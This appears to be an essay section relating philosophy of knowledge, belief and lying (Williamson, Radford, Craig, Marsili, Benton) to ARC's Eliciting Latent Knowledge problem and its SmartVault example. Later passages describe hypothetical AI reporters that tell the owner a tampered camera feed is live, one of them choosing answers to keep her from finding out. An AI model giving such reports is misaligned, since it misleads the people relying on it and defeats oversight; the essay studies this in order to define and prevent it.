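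By ARC's criteria, this predictor can know that a recording is playing, provided that its reporter understands the question. By Herrmann and Levinstein's standards for belief, it does well on accuracy and use, at least for this fact, but badly on coherence and uniformity. It seems better to read the two lists as describing different things, since ARC's criteria are about one fact and one input, while Herrmann and Levinstein describe a general way of representing what is true. If we took both lists at face value, we might have to say that the predictor knows something it doesn't quite believe, which most philosophers think is impossible.

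The lists also treat mistakes differently. A false alarm can never meet ARC's last criterion, but a tag that marks a false sentence as true is still a belief if tags of that kind generally meet the four standards. Harding's list requires that a representation be capable of misrepresenting. Herrmann and Levinstein consider this requirement redundant for beliefs, because any representation of truth could assign the wrong truth value to a claim.

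The main appeal of a target stated in terms of belief is therefore that it covers the predictor's mistakes, but it requires more structure inside the network. Researchers also still need the truth, since they have to calibrate the tags on questions whose answers they already know. Like ARC, they then have to go from questions that people can check to questions that people can't.

Herrmann and Levinstein allow that language models may contain nothing that meets their standards, in which case they think it would not be very useful to say that the models have beliefs. The belief version of ELK would then have little application, since an honest model would have no beliefs to report. The model might still predict tampered footage very well, and its owner would still want to know how it does so.

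## Comparison with knowledge-first epistemology

Most accounts of knowledge start with belief and add conditions, such as truth and good reasons. If they are right, a network without beliefs has no knowledge for ELK to elicit. Knowledge-first epistemology instead takes knowing as basic and explains believing in terms of it, as Williamson (2000) does in *A State of Mind*, the first chapter of *Knowledge and Its Limits*. ARC also asks what a model knows without first asking what it believes, but it has a different view of what one can say about knowledge.

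### Williamson's account of knowing

On the usual view, a woman who knows that it is raining is in the mental state of believing it, and whether her belief counts as knowledge depends on the weather and on how she came to believe it. Williamson thinks that knowing is itself a mental state, which she can be in only if it is raining.

It follows that people can't always tell which mental state they are in. Williamson imagines a well-informed citizen who hasn't yet heard of Lincoln's assassination. He still believes that Lincoln is President, and that he knows this, but he stopped knowing it when Lincoln died. People can be wrong about their other mental states too. Someone may think he doesn't care who wins a match until his disappointment shows that he was hoping for one side.

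This has an odd consequence for the predictor that receives identical inputs twice and assigns tampering a probability of 0.98 both times, although tampering occurs only the first time. If the predictor has a mind at all, it could be in different mental states on the two occasions even though every number in the network is the same. This gives a researcher who hopes to read mental states from a network's activity a reason to prefer belief to knowledge.

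Williamson doubts that anyone can define knowledge as belief plus something else. Since Gettier's 1963 paper, counterexamples have defeated a series of increasingly complicated definitions. Even a definition that survived would be a patchwork, and it would be hard to see why people care so much about meeting it. Knowledge requires truth, and perhaps belief, but that doesn't mean there is a missing ingredient to find. Everything red is coloured, but nobody can say what else makes a coloured thing red without using the word "red".

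Williamson instead describes knowledge as the most general factive mental state. Seeing that it is raining and remembering that it rained are both factive, and anyone who sees or remembers such a thing knows it. Knowing is to these states as being coloured is to being red or green. Believing something truly doesn't count as a factive mental state, because it combines a mental state, believing, with a condition outside the mind.

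Williamson explains believing something as, roughly, treating it as if one knew it, especially by relying on it when deciding what to do. Belief in this sense aims at knowledge, and he calls mere belief "a kind of botched knowing". He prefers this to his first attempt, which says that someone believes a thing if she can't tell her attitude to it from knowledge. Two cases count against that definition. A simple creature that merely wants there to be food nearby can't tell its desire from knowledge, because it has no concept of knowledge, but it doesn't rely on the food being there and doesn't believe that it is. And someone who believes in God by a leap of faith may be well aware that she doesn't know there is a God, but she still believes it and relies on it.

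### The burglar and the diamond

Many philosophers think that knowledge is redundant in explaining what people do. If a man buys a house because he wants to be happy and believes that the house will make him so, adding that he knows it will seems to explain nothing more. Williamson's best-known reply describes a burglar who ransacks a house all night, despite the risk of discovery, because he knew when he entered that there was a diamond in it. Logins's *Persistent burglars and knocks on doors* quotes the case from a later chapter of Williamson's book and defends it.

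Suppose he had only had a true belief. Someone might have told him that there was a diamond under the bed, when the only diamond was in a drawer. He would have been right that the house contained a diamond, but after looking under the bed he would probably have given up and left. If he knows about the diamond, his belief doesn't depend on a false premise of this kind, so what he finds during the night is less likely to change his mind. Write A for searching all night, K for entering with knowledge and B′ for entering with a true belief that falls short of knowledge. Then:

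P(A | K) > P(A | B′)

Suppose, using invented figures, that 90% of burglars who entered knowing the diamond was there still believe it is there at midnight, but only 40% of those who entered with a merely true belief do. If those who still believe always search until morning and the others leave, the probability of searching until morning is 0.9 for burglars who entered with knowledge and 0.4 for those who entered with a merely true belief.

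Magnus and Cohen (2003), in *Williamson on Knowledge and Psychological Explanation*, discuss a similar case. A man knocks on your door and you don't answer. If he knew you were in, he will probably take offence. If he truly believed you were in but had inferred it badly, your silence may make him reconsider. Magnus and Cohen reply that a true belief that will survive scrutiny explains his reaction just as well as knowledge does. They add that it might even explain more, since people sometimes forget what they know. In the burglar figures, the 40% whose beliefs last until midnight behave exactly like the knowers who still believe.

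Logins asks what "survive scrutiny" means. If it only means that the person holds the belief stubbornly, it won't cover the cases, because people who know things needn't be stubborn about them. If it means that the belief is secure whatever evidence turns up, the phrase may just be another way of referring to knowledge. Magnus and Cohen had anticipated something like this, pointing out that Williamson can't equate such secure belief with knowledge, since he denies that knowledge is belief plus other ingredients.

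Jens Kipper objected in 2018 that a belief lasting all night correlates more strongly with searching than the burglar's initial knowledge does. Logins answers that the correlation needn't be causal. Someone who walks around his office all afternoon may be digesting his lunch the whole time, but digestion doesn't make him walk. The comparison is a little unfair, because continuing to believe the diamond is there plausibly does keep the burglar searching.

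### A predictor that stays accurate

We have to separate the forecast from its success when applying the argument to the SmartVault's predictor. The network's internal state is enough to explain the forecast. In a false alarm, the predictor makes the same forecast as it would if a recording were going to play. Logins reports a similar objection from Bernard Molyneux, who imagines someone removing the diamond just before the burglar arrives. The burglar still searches all night, though he no longer knows that the diamond is there. Logins replies that knowledge can explain some searches without explaining all of them. This reply is reasonable for burglars, but there is less for knowledge to explain in a network that always gives the same forecast for the same inputs.

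The concept of knowledge is more useful for explaining why the forecasts keep succeeding. The predictor in the earlier example misread a harmless plan and was right only because an accomplice had started a recording. Suppose it is right 98 times in 100 when it reads a plan correctly and expects a recording, but only twice in 100 when it misreads a harmless plan, because it then depends on the accomplice happening to be at work. After a correct forecast, it will very probably be right the next time it reads a plan in the same way if it knew about the recording, but very probably wrong if it was lucky. The forecast is true in both cases, so knowledge predicts further success better than truth does. This is the burglar argument with many inputs instead of many hours.

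The burglar, however, tests a single belief against what he finds during the night, while the predictor uses the same method to work out a new forecast for each plan. We can explain the predictor's success by saying that its expectation was true and came from a method that is right 98% of the time. Researchers can measure that percentage without deciding whether the predictor knows anything, which makes Magnus and Cohen's reply stronger here than in the burglar's case. ARC's demand for a robust correlation plays much the same role as the method's reliability.

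A defender of the knowledge-first view could ask which plans the percentage covers. In the example of the cut cable, the predictor caught nearly all the tampering in training but missed most of it later. Deciding which period counts might first require judging whether the predictor knew about the recording. But researchers can give the owner figures for both periods, which would be more useful to her than a judgment about whether the predictor knew.

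### Knowing without believing

The main challenge to the view that knowledge requires belief is Colin Radford's 1966 example of the nervous examinee. A student, Jean, is sure that he knows no English history. When asked for dates, he gets many of them right, including the death of Queen Elizabeth in 1603, although he feels that he is guessing. Radford thought that Jean knew the date without believing it.

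Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2011), in *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, tried a version of the story on people at the University of Wisconsin. Kate has memorised the date, but she panics when the teacher announces that there is one minute left, and she writes "1603" as a guess. Four other stories describe people whose behaviour conflicts with what they have learned:

- a driver who heads absent-mindedly for a bridge he has read is closed;
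- a professor who treats athletes as less able than other students despite good evidence that they aren't;
- a woman who shouts a warning when her friend turns on a tap, because they have been watching a film in which aliens fly out of taps;
- a husband who explains away overwhelming evidence of his wife's affair.

Each person read one story and answered one question, either whether the character knew the fact or whether the character believed it. Thirty people answered each version.

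| Story | Said the character knows | Said the character believes |
|---|---|---|
| Unconfident examinee | 87% | 37% |
| Absent-minded driver | 67% | 50% |
| Prejudiced professor | 63% | 23% |
| Frightened film-watcher | 83% | 30% |
| Self-deceived husband | 87% | 67% |
| All five | 77% | 41% |

The differences for the driver and the husband were not statistically significant. The survey also can't show directly how many people would say that Kate knows the date *and* doesn't believe it, because nobody answered both questions. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel conclude only that Radford's view isn't clearly counterintuitive, so philosophers who reject it should argue for their own view.

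In a blog post about their paper *Knowing that p without believing that p*, Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel explain the results with Gilbert Ryle's idea that "know" describes a capacity to get things right, while "believe" describes a tendency. Someone can have a capacity without the corresponding tendency. Schwitzgebel adds, in *Problematizing b condition on knowledge* (2013), that a fact must still register with the knower in some way. He and Myers-Schulz suggest that the knower must be able to act on the stored information.

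Rose and Schaffer (2012), in *Knowledge Entails Dispositional Belief*, reply that "believe" has two senses. An *occurrent* belief is a thought someone consciously endorses, while a *dispositional* belief is information available to the mind for endorsement. Kate has no occurrent belief about the date, but people know many things they aren't thinking about, so knowledge can't require occurrent belief. She does have a dispositional belief, because the date is in her memory and presumably guides what she writes. Panic masks this belief, much as packing stops a fragile glass from breaking when it is hit. When Rose and Schaffer reran the studies with wording that brought out the dispositional sense, the results reversed. The question remained open, however. *God Knows (but Does God Believe?)* (2013) reports four more studies and concludes that philosophers shouldn't simply assume that knowledge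 requires belief.

Williamson thinks the case is unclear. The examinee is hardly disposed to rely on the date, so she doesn't clearly believe it or clearly know it. He adds that if she had learned the wrong dates and repeated them just as hesitantly, she would be in a somewhat belief-like state, and that she is in the same state when the dates are right.

Whether the predictor is in Kate's position depends on which notion of belief we use. It uses the information that a recording will play to forecast the shadow, which may be enough for knowledge as Schwitzgebel describes it. But a network that only produces video can't endorse anything, so it is doubtful that it has a dispositional belief in Rose and Schaffer's sense. If its reporter is a human simulator, one could say that the belief is masked. But Kate's panic will pass, and she may well remember the date later that day, whereas training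 has made the human simulator answer as it does, and the predictor's information will stay out of the answers until someone changes the reporter.

Children may also learn to think about knowledge before they learn to think about belief. Williamson cites evidence collected by the psychologist Josef Perner that children understand ignorance before error. According to Logins, Jennifer Nagel built on such findings, while Aidan McGlynn objected that Perner assumed a causal theory of knowledge like Dretske's, which fits badly with the claim that children grasp knowledge first. Logins answers that one can accept Perner's data without his theory. Nagel's explanation for the order is that a child can often work out what someone knows from a fact in front of them both, whereas a false belief doesn't match anything around them. In *Knowledge before belief* (2021), Phillips and colleagues likewise argue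 that representing what others know is more basic than representing what they believe.

These findings concern the concepts people use, so they don't show that anyone can know without believing. A child might understand knowledge before belief even if every knower has beliefs. But the findings could help explain why it seems natural to ask whether the predictor knows about the tampering, before anyone has decided whether it has beliefs.

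### ARC's criteria as an analysis of knowledge

Williamson and ARC both use knowledge to explain success without first having to establish that the knower has a belief. They differ over whether one can say what knowledge consists of. ARC's criteria involve correlation, causal use and what would happen if the facts were different. If someone offered these criteria as a definition of knowledge, Williamson would expect counterexamples, such as the predictor that was right because of the accomplice.

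The criteria may even include much of what Williamson means by belief. When the predictor forecasts a still shadow because it expects a recording, it relies on there being a recording much as it would if it knew there was one, and it does the same in a false alarm. If forecasting is enough like deciding what to do, the predictor believes there is a recording in both cases. ARC also requires the recording to be playing and the feature to be robustly correlated with recordings. On this reading, predictive use amounts to a true belief from a reliable source, the kind of analysis Williamson thinks will fail.

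Christiano and colleagues can avoid the objection because they only list signs that a model knew better, and Williamson can accept such signs. A doctor can similarly treat a fever as evidence of an infection without defining infections as fevers. Williamson agrees that whether someone knows something often depends on causes and justifications, and he suggests that some mental states require a particular history. For example, nobody can remember an event without the right causal connection to it.

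Eliciting Latent Knowledge also differs from Williamson over concepts. For Williamson, a person can know something only if she grasps the proposition. Someone who has never heard of chess can see a situation in which Olga is playing chess, but can't see *that* she is playing chess. On his view, the AI that describes the world as changing physical fields could likewise detect a chair without knowing that it is a chair.

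ARC's criterion about language partly deals with this by requiring the AI to understand the human's words. But ARC counts the predictor and the reporter as one model. The predictor might track the diamond without having the concept of a diamond, while a reporter that simulates people has the concept but doesn't use information about where the diamond is. If one person watches Olga's game without knowing what chess is, and another understands chess but is in the next room, it would be odd to say that the pair know she is playing chess. Similarly, the model probably needs some working connection between its two parts before we can say it knows the diamond has gone.

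### Informants and sources of information

Edward Craig instead asked, in *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990), what people need the concept of knowledge for. They often have to get true beliefs from others, so they need a way to pick out good informants, people who are likely to be right about a question and whom others can recognise as such. To say that a woman knows whether the bridge is closed is to recommend asking her. Williamson finds the attempt interesting but thinks it stays too close to the old programme, because it treats the need for true beliefs as more basic than the need for knowledge.

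Craig distinguishes informants, who tell us something, from mere sources of information, from which we can work it out. A man who comes in with a wet coat is a source of information about the rain, and he becomes an informant if he says that it is raining. In these terms, researchers who examine a network's activity use the predictor as a source, while the goal of ELK is to turn it into an informant. A human simulator is a bad informant even though it has access to the predictor, which is a good source.

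A thief knows where he has hidden a diamond even if he will never say, so "knows" can't apply only to people who are ready to inform us. If it did, a model with such a reporter wouldn't know about the tampering, and there would be nothing left to elicit. Craig thought the concept would come to cover people who would be good informants for someone other than the person asking, or in other circumstances. The model could then count as knowing because it would be a good informant if it had a direct translator. But this may be too broad, since a tree fitted with a suitable machine could report its age from its rings. ARC's requirement of use excludes the tree, which doesn't use the number of its rings to predict anything.

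### Whether language models know and believe

The same distinction matters in *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024), which considers a short argument that language models have beliefs. According to the argument, the models seem to know a lot about the world, and whoever knows something believes it, so the models have beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues find this too simple to be persuasive, because we can learn about the world from a dictionary, or about wildlife from tracks in the snow, though neither the dictionary nor the snow knows anything.

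They look instead at what makes a state a belief. Someone who isn't a head chef makes no mistake by imagining that he is one, but he does make a mistake by believing it, because beliefs are supposed to be true. Training on text alone doesn't give a language model's internal states this standard. It favors states that help predict the next word, and a false but simple picture of the world might do that well. But if people rate the model's answers partly for truthfulness, and further training adjusts the model to earn better ratings, some of its states may acquire truth as a standard and so become beliefs.

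By this argument, a SmartVault predictor trained only on footage would have no beliefs. If knowledge requires belief, it would have no knowledge either, however well it forecast the effects of tampering. Training a reporter on human judgments might not help, because it could produce a human simulator. But the argument may also rule out human beliefs, which people clearly have. Natural selection favoured brains that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, and it favoured true beliefs only to the extent that they helped with that. A predictor's states might likewise be beliefs, even if training rewarded accuracy about the world only to the extent that it improved forecasts.

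Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, adapt five philosophical definitions to language models. They also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. Respondents rated a statement of each definition from 1 (complete disagreement) to 5 (complete agreement). In the table, ratings of 1 or 2 count as disagreement and ratings of 4 or 5 as agreement.

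| A model knows a claim if | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| It is true, and the model believes it and all that follows from it, without contradiction | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| It is true, and the model believes it with some justification | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| The claim is in the model's "knowledge bank" | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| It is true, and the model believes it only because it aims at the truth | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
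| The model believes it, and this helps it make other correct, relevant predictions | 60% disagreed | 36% disagreed, 31% agreed |

To show that the definitions can give different results, Fierro and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model made by Meta, about platypuses. The model answered that platypuses are mammals, have fur and lay eggs, but also that mammals don't lay eggs. Its answers about eggs imply that platypuses aren't mammals, so it doesn't know that platypuses are mammals by the first definition. It does know this by the second definition, because it could explain step by step why they count as mammals, and by the last, because most of what it infers from the claim is correct.

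The "knowledge bank" definition is meant to represent Williamson's view but misrepresents it. Fierro and colleagues describe the view as relativist, with truth depending on the agent, and mention an extreme version on which a model knows whatever it asserts. But Williamson says that people can know only what is true. In his example, a citizen who hasn't heard that Lincoln is dead no longer knows who is President, whatever he would assert. The heavy vote against the "knowledge bank" definition is therefore weak evidence against knowledge-first epistemology.

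The last definition is closest to ARC's predictive use. Both connect knowledge with getting other things right, but Fierro and colleagues require belief and look at the claims that follow from it, while ARC looks for a feature that improves the model's performance on its training task. Fierro and colleagues suspect that the word "useful" in their survey deterred some philosophers because it seemed to mean useful for a user's goal. ARC means useful to the model, so the vote doesn't count directly against its criteria.

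Of the philosophers, 54% said that language models do not already know things and 11% said that they do. Of the computer scientists, 31% said no and 34% said yes. More people in both groups said that such models could know things in principle (24% of philosophers and 55% of computer scientists).

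## Definitions of lying: does the liar need to know or only to believe?

Traditionally, a liar is someone who says what he believes to be false. Some philosophers who take knowledge as basic have more recently argued that he must know it is false. ARC's report doesn't define honesty, but its test for failure resembles this newer view, because a model fails only if it knew that another answer was better.

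### The belief account

James Mahon's survey *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, divides the traditional definition of lying into four conditions. First, the liar must make a statement, which he can do by nodding or in Morse code but not by faking a limp or keeping quiet. Second, he must believe the statement is false. Third, he must address it to someone he believes is a person who can understand it. Nobody can therefore lie to a goldfish or a robot, though a customer can lie to her bank by typing false answers into a cash machine. Fourth, he must intend that person to believe the statement.

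Viebahn's *What does it take to tell a lie?* reports that philosophers widely accept that a liar asserts something he disbelieves, but dispute whether he must also intend to deceive. Suppose a headmaster has caught a student cheating. The student knows the headmaster won't believe a denial, but he denies it anyway because he prefers the punishment for denying it to the punishment for confessing. He seems to be lying, though he has no hope of deceiving anyone. Benton's *Lying, Belief, and Knowledge* therefore suggests that a liar only has to intend to represent himself as believing what he says.

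On most versions of the belief account, a liar can say something true by mistake. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, Fascist guards ask a prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, where his comrade Ramon Gris is hiding. Ibbieta thinks Gris is with his cousins, so he tells the guards to look in the cemetery. Gris happens to be there, and the guards arrest him. Ibbieta lied by the traditional definition. Augustine wrote in about 395 that a man may say a true thing "and yet lie" if he thinks it false.

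This is because the account treats lying as a conflict between what someone says and what he thinks. Pepp explains in *Truth Serum, Liar Serum, and Some Problems about Saying what You Think* that Aquinas thought the Latin word for a lie, *mendacium*, was apt because it suggested something said contrary to the mind. Ibbieta's words conflicted with his thoughts no matter where Gris was hiding. For the same reason, a politician who sincerely but wrongly says that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction isn't lying.

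A minority of philosophers, including Thomas Carson, keep the belief requirement but add that the statement must be false. On their view, Ibbieta tried to lie and failed.

### The knowledge account

The knowledge account also implies that Ibbieta didn't lie, since his statement was true and he therefore couldn't know it was false. But it excludes some speakers who say something false and believe it is false. If their belief rests on bad reasons, or is right only by luck, they don't know the statement is false, so on this account they aren't lying.

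Defenders of the view that a liar must know his statement is false mostly rely on Williamson's proposed rule that one must assert something only if one knows it. People often talk as if they accept this rule. They can reasonably respond to an assertion with "How do you know?", and "The match is today but I don't know that it is" sounds inconsistent. In *Extensions and Connections*, Turri suggests that lying is cheating at assertion. Cheating means knowingly breaking a rule, and Turri proposes that a speaker follows the rule when he says what he knows to be true and cheats when he says what he knows to be false.

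Marsili, in *Lying*, points out a gap in this argument. Suppose someone tells his friend that a horse will win, well aware that he only has a hunch. He has knowingly broken the rule, because he knows that he doesn't know the horse will win. But he believes what he said, and nobody would call it a lie. The rule and the definition of cheating together imply only that a liar knows he *doesn't know* his statement to be true, which is much weaker than knowing it to be false. Ben Holguín, who also defends the knowledge account, closes the gap by assuming that a liar asserts the negation of what he ought to have asserted. Marsili replies that this assumption is more or less the knowledge account itself.

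Benton uses the rule to distinguish three ways of asserting something. A speaker asserts something reasonably if he believes he knows it, negligently if he doesn't consider whether he knows it, and viciously if he believes he doesn't know it. A lie is a vicious assertion by someone who knows the opposite is true. Benton can therefore criticise Ibbieta for a vicious assertion without calling him a liar.

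Benton also describes a case that the belief account seems to get wrong. An author has carefully researched every claim in her book and believes them all. But the book is long and she knows she makes mistakes, so she also believes that at least one claim is false. If she asserts all the claims together as one conjunction, she asserts something she believes to be false. Benton supposes that most of us wouldn't call this a lie. It isn't a lie under the knowledge account, because she doesn't *know* that the book contains a mistake.

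John and Angelo Turri tested whether people think a speaker has lied if he believes his statement is false but it is actually true. In their story, federal agents ask Jacob where his friend Mary is. He thinks she is at her brother's house, so he says she is at the grocery store, which is where she actually is. When people could only answer yes or no to whether Jacob lied, a very large majority said yes. But when they could also answer that he had tried to lie and failed, nearly everyone chose that answer. In a later study, nearly everyone said that Jacob only thought he had lied. John Turri concluded that people had called the statement a lie only because they had too few answers to choose from.

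Other researchers disputed this, and Marsili reports that the Turris retreated to the claim that only *typical* lies have to be false. A later paper, *Does lying require objective falsity?*, presents three experiments and argues that researchers had misinterpreted the findings that seemed to support a falsity requirement. Even the original results would support Carson's view as much as the knowledge account, because they suggest that a lie must be false but not that the liar must know it is.

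### Pinocchio and his twins

Marsili's counterexamples adapt the *New Evil Demon* problem, in which a demon gives someone false experiences indistinguishable from real ones. The victim is wrong about nearly everything but seems no less reasonable than an ordinary person with the same experiences.

In Marsili's version, Pinocchio sees Lucignolo steal an apple from Berlicche, then tells Berlicche that Eugenio took it. Pinocchio's twin, Malocchio, lives in a world where a demon deceives him. His experiences are indistinguishable from Pinocchio's, and he forms the same belief and tells the same story. Malocchio can't know anything about the world around him, so by the knowledge account only Pinocchio lied, even though both acted on the same evidence and with the same malice.

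In a less exotic case, Pinocchio owes Lucignolo 15 liras and has 20 hidden in his schoolbag, but says that he doesn't have 15 liras on him. Another twin, Bucocchio, does the same, unaware that some of his coins have fallen out through a hole. If he has lost more than five liras, what he says is true. If he has lost five or fewer, it is false, but he doesn't know that it is false, because he is right about having enough money only by luck. Readers who think that lies must be false can accept that Bucocchio didn't lie if he lost more than five, but it is much harder to accept that he didn't lie if he lost two.

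The last pair of twins have different evidence. At a séance, Pinocchio hears that his grandfather left all his money to a woman, and becomes convinced that she is Auntie Sue. He is angry with her, so he tells her that the money went to charity. Auntocchio says the same to his own aunt after a notary has confirmed that she inherited everything. Pinocchio happens to be right about the will, but a séance can't give him knowledge. The knowledge account therefore implies that only Auntocchio lied, but relying on a medium instead of a notary shouldn't stop Pinocchio's statement from being a lie.

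Defenders of the knowledge account can say that the unlucky twins tried to lie and failed, and that we mistake our disapproval of the attempt for a judgment that they lied. Holguín suggests that if one person deserves criticism for an act, anyone internally identical to that person deserves some criticism too. Marsili answers that the twins seem to deserve *equal* criticism. A principle strong enough to require that would imply that attempted murder is as bad as murder, which is controversial. Even the stronger principle wouldn't apply to the séance, because Pinocchio and Auntocchio aren't internally identical.

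Marsili also objects that the knowledge account can make whether someone lied depend on things outside the speaker's control. This objection is less persuasive, because nearly any account has that consequence. If a man types a false message to his sister and the network fails before he sends it, he hasn't lied to her, even though he wanted to.

A broader defence is that our intuitions about these cases are unreliable. But Holguín needs separate explanations for the cases involving true statements, lucky beliefs, poor evidence and uncertainty. Marsili notes that each additional assumption makes it less likely that they are all correct. One could also weaken the account, as *La naturaleza de la mentira* (2024) does. It argues only that a *paradigmatic* lie consists of saying what one knows to be false, which leaves room for less typical lies.

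Wiegmann and Viebahn (2021), in *True lies and Moorean redundancy*, argue against the view that a lie must be false by comparing assertions that differ only in content that seems redundant. Suppose Ibbieta had said, "Gris is in the cemetery, and I believe he is in the cemetery." Ibbieta does not believe this, so he knows that the second half is false and therefore that the whole statement is false. If lying requires knowing that one's statement is false, the longer statement is a lie but "Gris is in the cemetery" alone is not. It is hard to believe that Ibbieta would become a liar only by adding that he believes what he said.

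The belief account better fits what people ordinarily mean by "lie". Marsili allows that the knowledge account may still be useful as a theoretical construct, and ARC needs only that, because it is judging training methods rather than defining an English word.

### Four cases in the SmartVault

ARC's test and the knowledge account both require the model or speaker to have known the truth, so neither can be used to fault someone who is wrong about the facts.

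ARC compares answers, while definitions of lying concern whether a single statement is false. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino that week. She replies that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks, which is true, but she went on a date with him the night before. Mary hasn't lied by either account, because she believes and knows that what she said is true. But she also knows that "yes" would have been a better answer, so a reporter that dodged a question in this way could fail ARC's test.

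The two approaches can also differ when the answer is yes or no. Suppose the SmartVault's owner asks whether the camera will show live footage, and in each case the predictor expects it to show a recording. To apply the definitions of lying, assume for now that the reporter asserts its answers and that the predictor's expectation counts as the model's belief. In the lucky case, the predictor misreads a harmless plan, but the thief's accomplice starts a recording anyway.

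| Predictor's expectation of a recording | What the camera shows | Reporter's answer | Belief account | Knowledge account | ARC's criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | A recording | "Live" (false) | Lie | Lie | Failure |
| Mistaken | Live footage | "Live" (true) | Lie | No lie | No failure |
| Mistaken | Live footage | "A recording" (false) | No lie | No lie | No failure |
| Correct by luck | A recording | "Live" (false) | Lie | No lie | Failure, if meeting the criteria is enough for knowledge |

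ARC's criteria match the knowledge account when the reporter contradicts a mistaken predictor. They match the belief account when the predictor is right by luck, because they don't require the predictor to have good grounds for its expectation. If Christiano and colleagues denied that the lucky predictor knew about the recording, their verdicts would match the knowledge account in all four cases.

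If we apply ARC's criteria as written, however, they rule out the same answers in these cases as Carson's view that a lie must be both false and believed to be false, even though the criteria don't mention belief. On Carson's view, Bucocchio lies if he still has 15 liras in his pocket and doesn't lie if he has lost too many.

A reporter that faithfully passes on the predictor's mistake is not at fault under any of the three approaches, even if the owner loses her diamond because of it.

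### Insincerity combined with error

Suppose the predictor expects a recording for 100 plans, and the reporter says "live" each time. If the predictor is right about 98 of them, the reporter gives 98 false answers that could count as failures by ARC's standard. If a much worse predictor is right about only 60, there are at most 60 failures. By the belief account, the reporter has lied 100 times in both cases, because it contradicted the predictor every time. Counting ARC's failures would therefore make the reporter look better when the predictor is worse.

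This matters little in the contest between builder and breaker, because the breaker can choose a situation where the predictor is right. But developers who audit a trained model can't choose what happens in the world. If they test it on a task where its predictions are poor, they may find few failures and conclude that the reporter is better than it is.

A longer question might catch the insincere reporter, much as Ibbieta's longer statement exposed his insincerity. The owner could ask, "Is the feed live, and does the predictor expect it to be live?" If the predictor expects a recording, "yes" is false even if the feed is live. But half of this question is about the predictor, and ARC's criteria cover only questions about the outside world. Answers about the predictor's expectations would need a separate test.

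Christiano and colleagues could reply that the owner wants information and has no interest in blaming a reporter, whereas much of Marsili's argument depends on the claim that the twins are equally blameworthy. If the predictor wrongly expects the feed to be a recording and the reporter says that it is live, the owner hears the truth. An honest reporter would have misled her by saying that it was a recording.

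This is a good reply if she only cares about one answer, but the same reporter will mislead her whenever the predictor is right. Even this true answer may not give her what she wanted. Benton observes that lies frustrate people's efforts to get knowledge from what others tell them. The reporter would also have said "live" if the predictor had correctly expected a recording, so if that answer is her only evidence, she is right by luck and doesn't know that the feed is live. So even an owner who only wants information has a reason to care whether the reporter is sincere.

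### Whether a human simulator lies

The table treats the reporter as a speaker with beliefs. A human simulator may not meet the conditions for lying at all.

The reporter may not even make statements. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites a common definition of making a statement, which requires the speaker to believe that a sentence has a standard use in some language and to intend the listener to recognise that he is using it that way. A network trained to produce the right label might have no such intention. The owner might treat its answers as assertions, but that wouldn't make them statements, just as a thermometer doesn't make a statement when she treats its reading as a report of the temperature. A customer might lie to a bank through a cash machine, but the developers aren't lying to the owner through the reporter, because they don't know about the tampering and want the reporter to answer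 correctly.

It is also unclear whether the human simulator believes its answer is false, since it doesn't use the predictor's information about tampering. Benton describes a similar case in which a man finds the mobile phone his wife has left behind, which looks like his own, and later starts to call her on it out of habit. He knows she doesn't have her phone, but for a moment he believes she does. If he tells someone at that moment that she has it with her, he says something he knows to be false, but he isn't lying. Benton's version of the knowledge account excludes such cases by requiring that the liar not also believe what he says.

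ARC's criteria have no such exception, because they treat the predictor and the reporter as one model. This seems right for the owner's purposes. Someone who urgently needs to reach the wife needs to know where her phone is, and her husband's sincerity doesn't help them find it.

Pepp discusses a professor whose beliefs conflict in another way. Her hiring decisions show that, deep down, she believes British universities are the best in the world, though she isn't aware of this belief. After considering the evidence, she judges that foreign degrees are just as good. To protect university funding, she tells a newspaper that British universities are the best. She seems to be lying, although she says what she believes deep down. The case shows that information stored somewhere in a speaker doesn't determine whether she is sincere. It might also suggest that lying depends on what a speaker is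 disposed to reject in her own mind as she speaks. Pepp finds counterexamples to this proposal too, so it can't settle the question, but by that standard the human simulator isn't lying, since nothing in it need reject the answer it gives.

A human simulator need not intend to deceive the owner, or have any other aim concerning what the owner believes. It gives reassuring answers because training rewarded answers that matched people's labels. Harry Frankfurt called this sort of indifference "bullshit", which Easwaran (2023) summarises as a statement made without regard to truth or falsity. That describes the human simulator better than "lie" does, though its answers aren't careless, because it may do a lot of computation to work out what a person would think.

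Another reporter might check whether the predictor expects a recording, then choose whatever answer will keep the owner from finding out. This reporter is much closer to being a liar, if it has beliefs and intentions at all. Both reporters will tell her that a tampered camera is live, and ARC wants a training method that produces neither.

### Lies under uncertainty

Both accounts of lying need some adjustment for speakers who aren't sure. Marsili describes a cook who is fairly confident, but not certain, that he put nutmeg in a curry. A guest with a mild intolerance to nutmeg asks whether there is any in it. The cook can't be bothered to make something else, so he says there isn't. This seems to be a lie, even though he neither knows nor fully believes that what he said is false.

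Marsili proposes that a lie only requires the speaker to be more confident that the statement is false than that it is true. On this view, if the predictor gives tampering a probability of 0.7 and the reporter says "no tampering", the answer is insincere, though it is not a lie on the knowledge account. Marsili adds in *Immoral lies and partial beliefs* that a lie violates sincerity more seriously the more confident the speaker is that it is false. The same answer would therefore be a worse violation if the predictor gave tampering a probability of 0.98.

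This proposal also differs from Friedl and colleagues' definition of honesty when a question has several possible answers. Their definition lets the predictor say the diamond is in the vault when the vault is only the most likely of three places. By Marsili's standard, that assertion is insincere if the predictor thinks the diamond is probably somewhere else. The reporter could avoid the problem by saying "probably not in the vault".

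Sam Fox Krauss proposed a condition that depends on the listener instead. On his view, someone lies only if he expects his statement, if trusted, to make the listener's credence less accurate. Suppose the predictor's credence that there was no tampering is 0.51, the owner's is 0.80, and the answer "no tampering" would raise hers to 0.95. Her credence would then be 0.44 away from the predictor's, up from 0.29, so the answer meets Krauss's condition even though the predictor thinks it slightly more likely to be true than false. This fits the owner's interests, because she would want to hear about a 49% risk of tampering.

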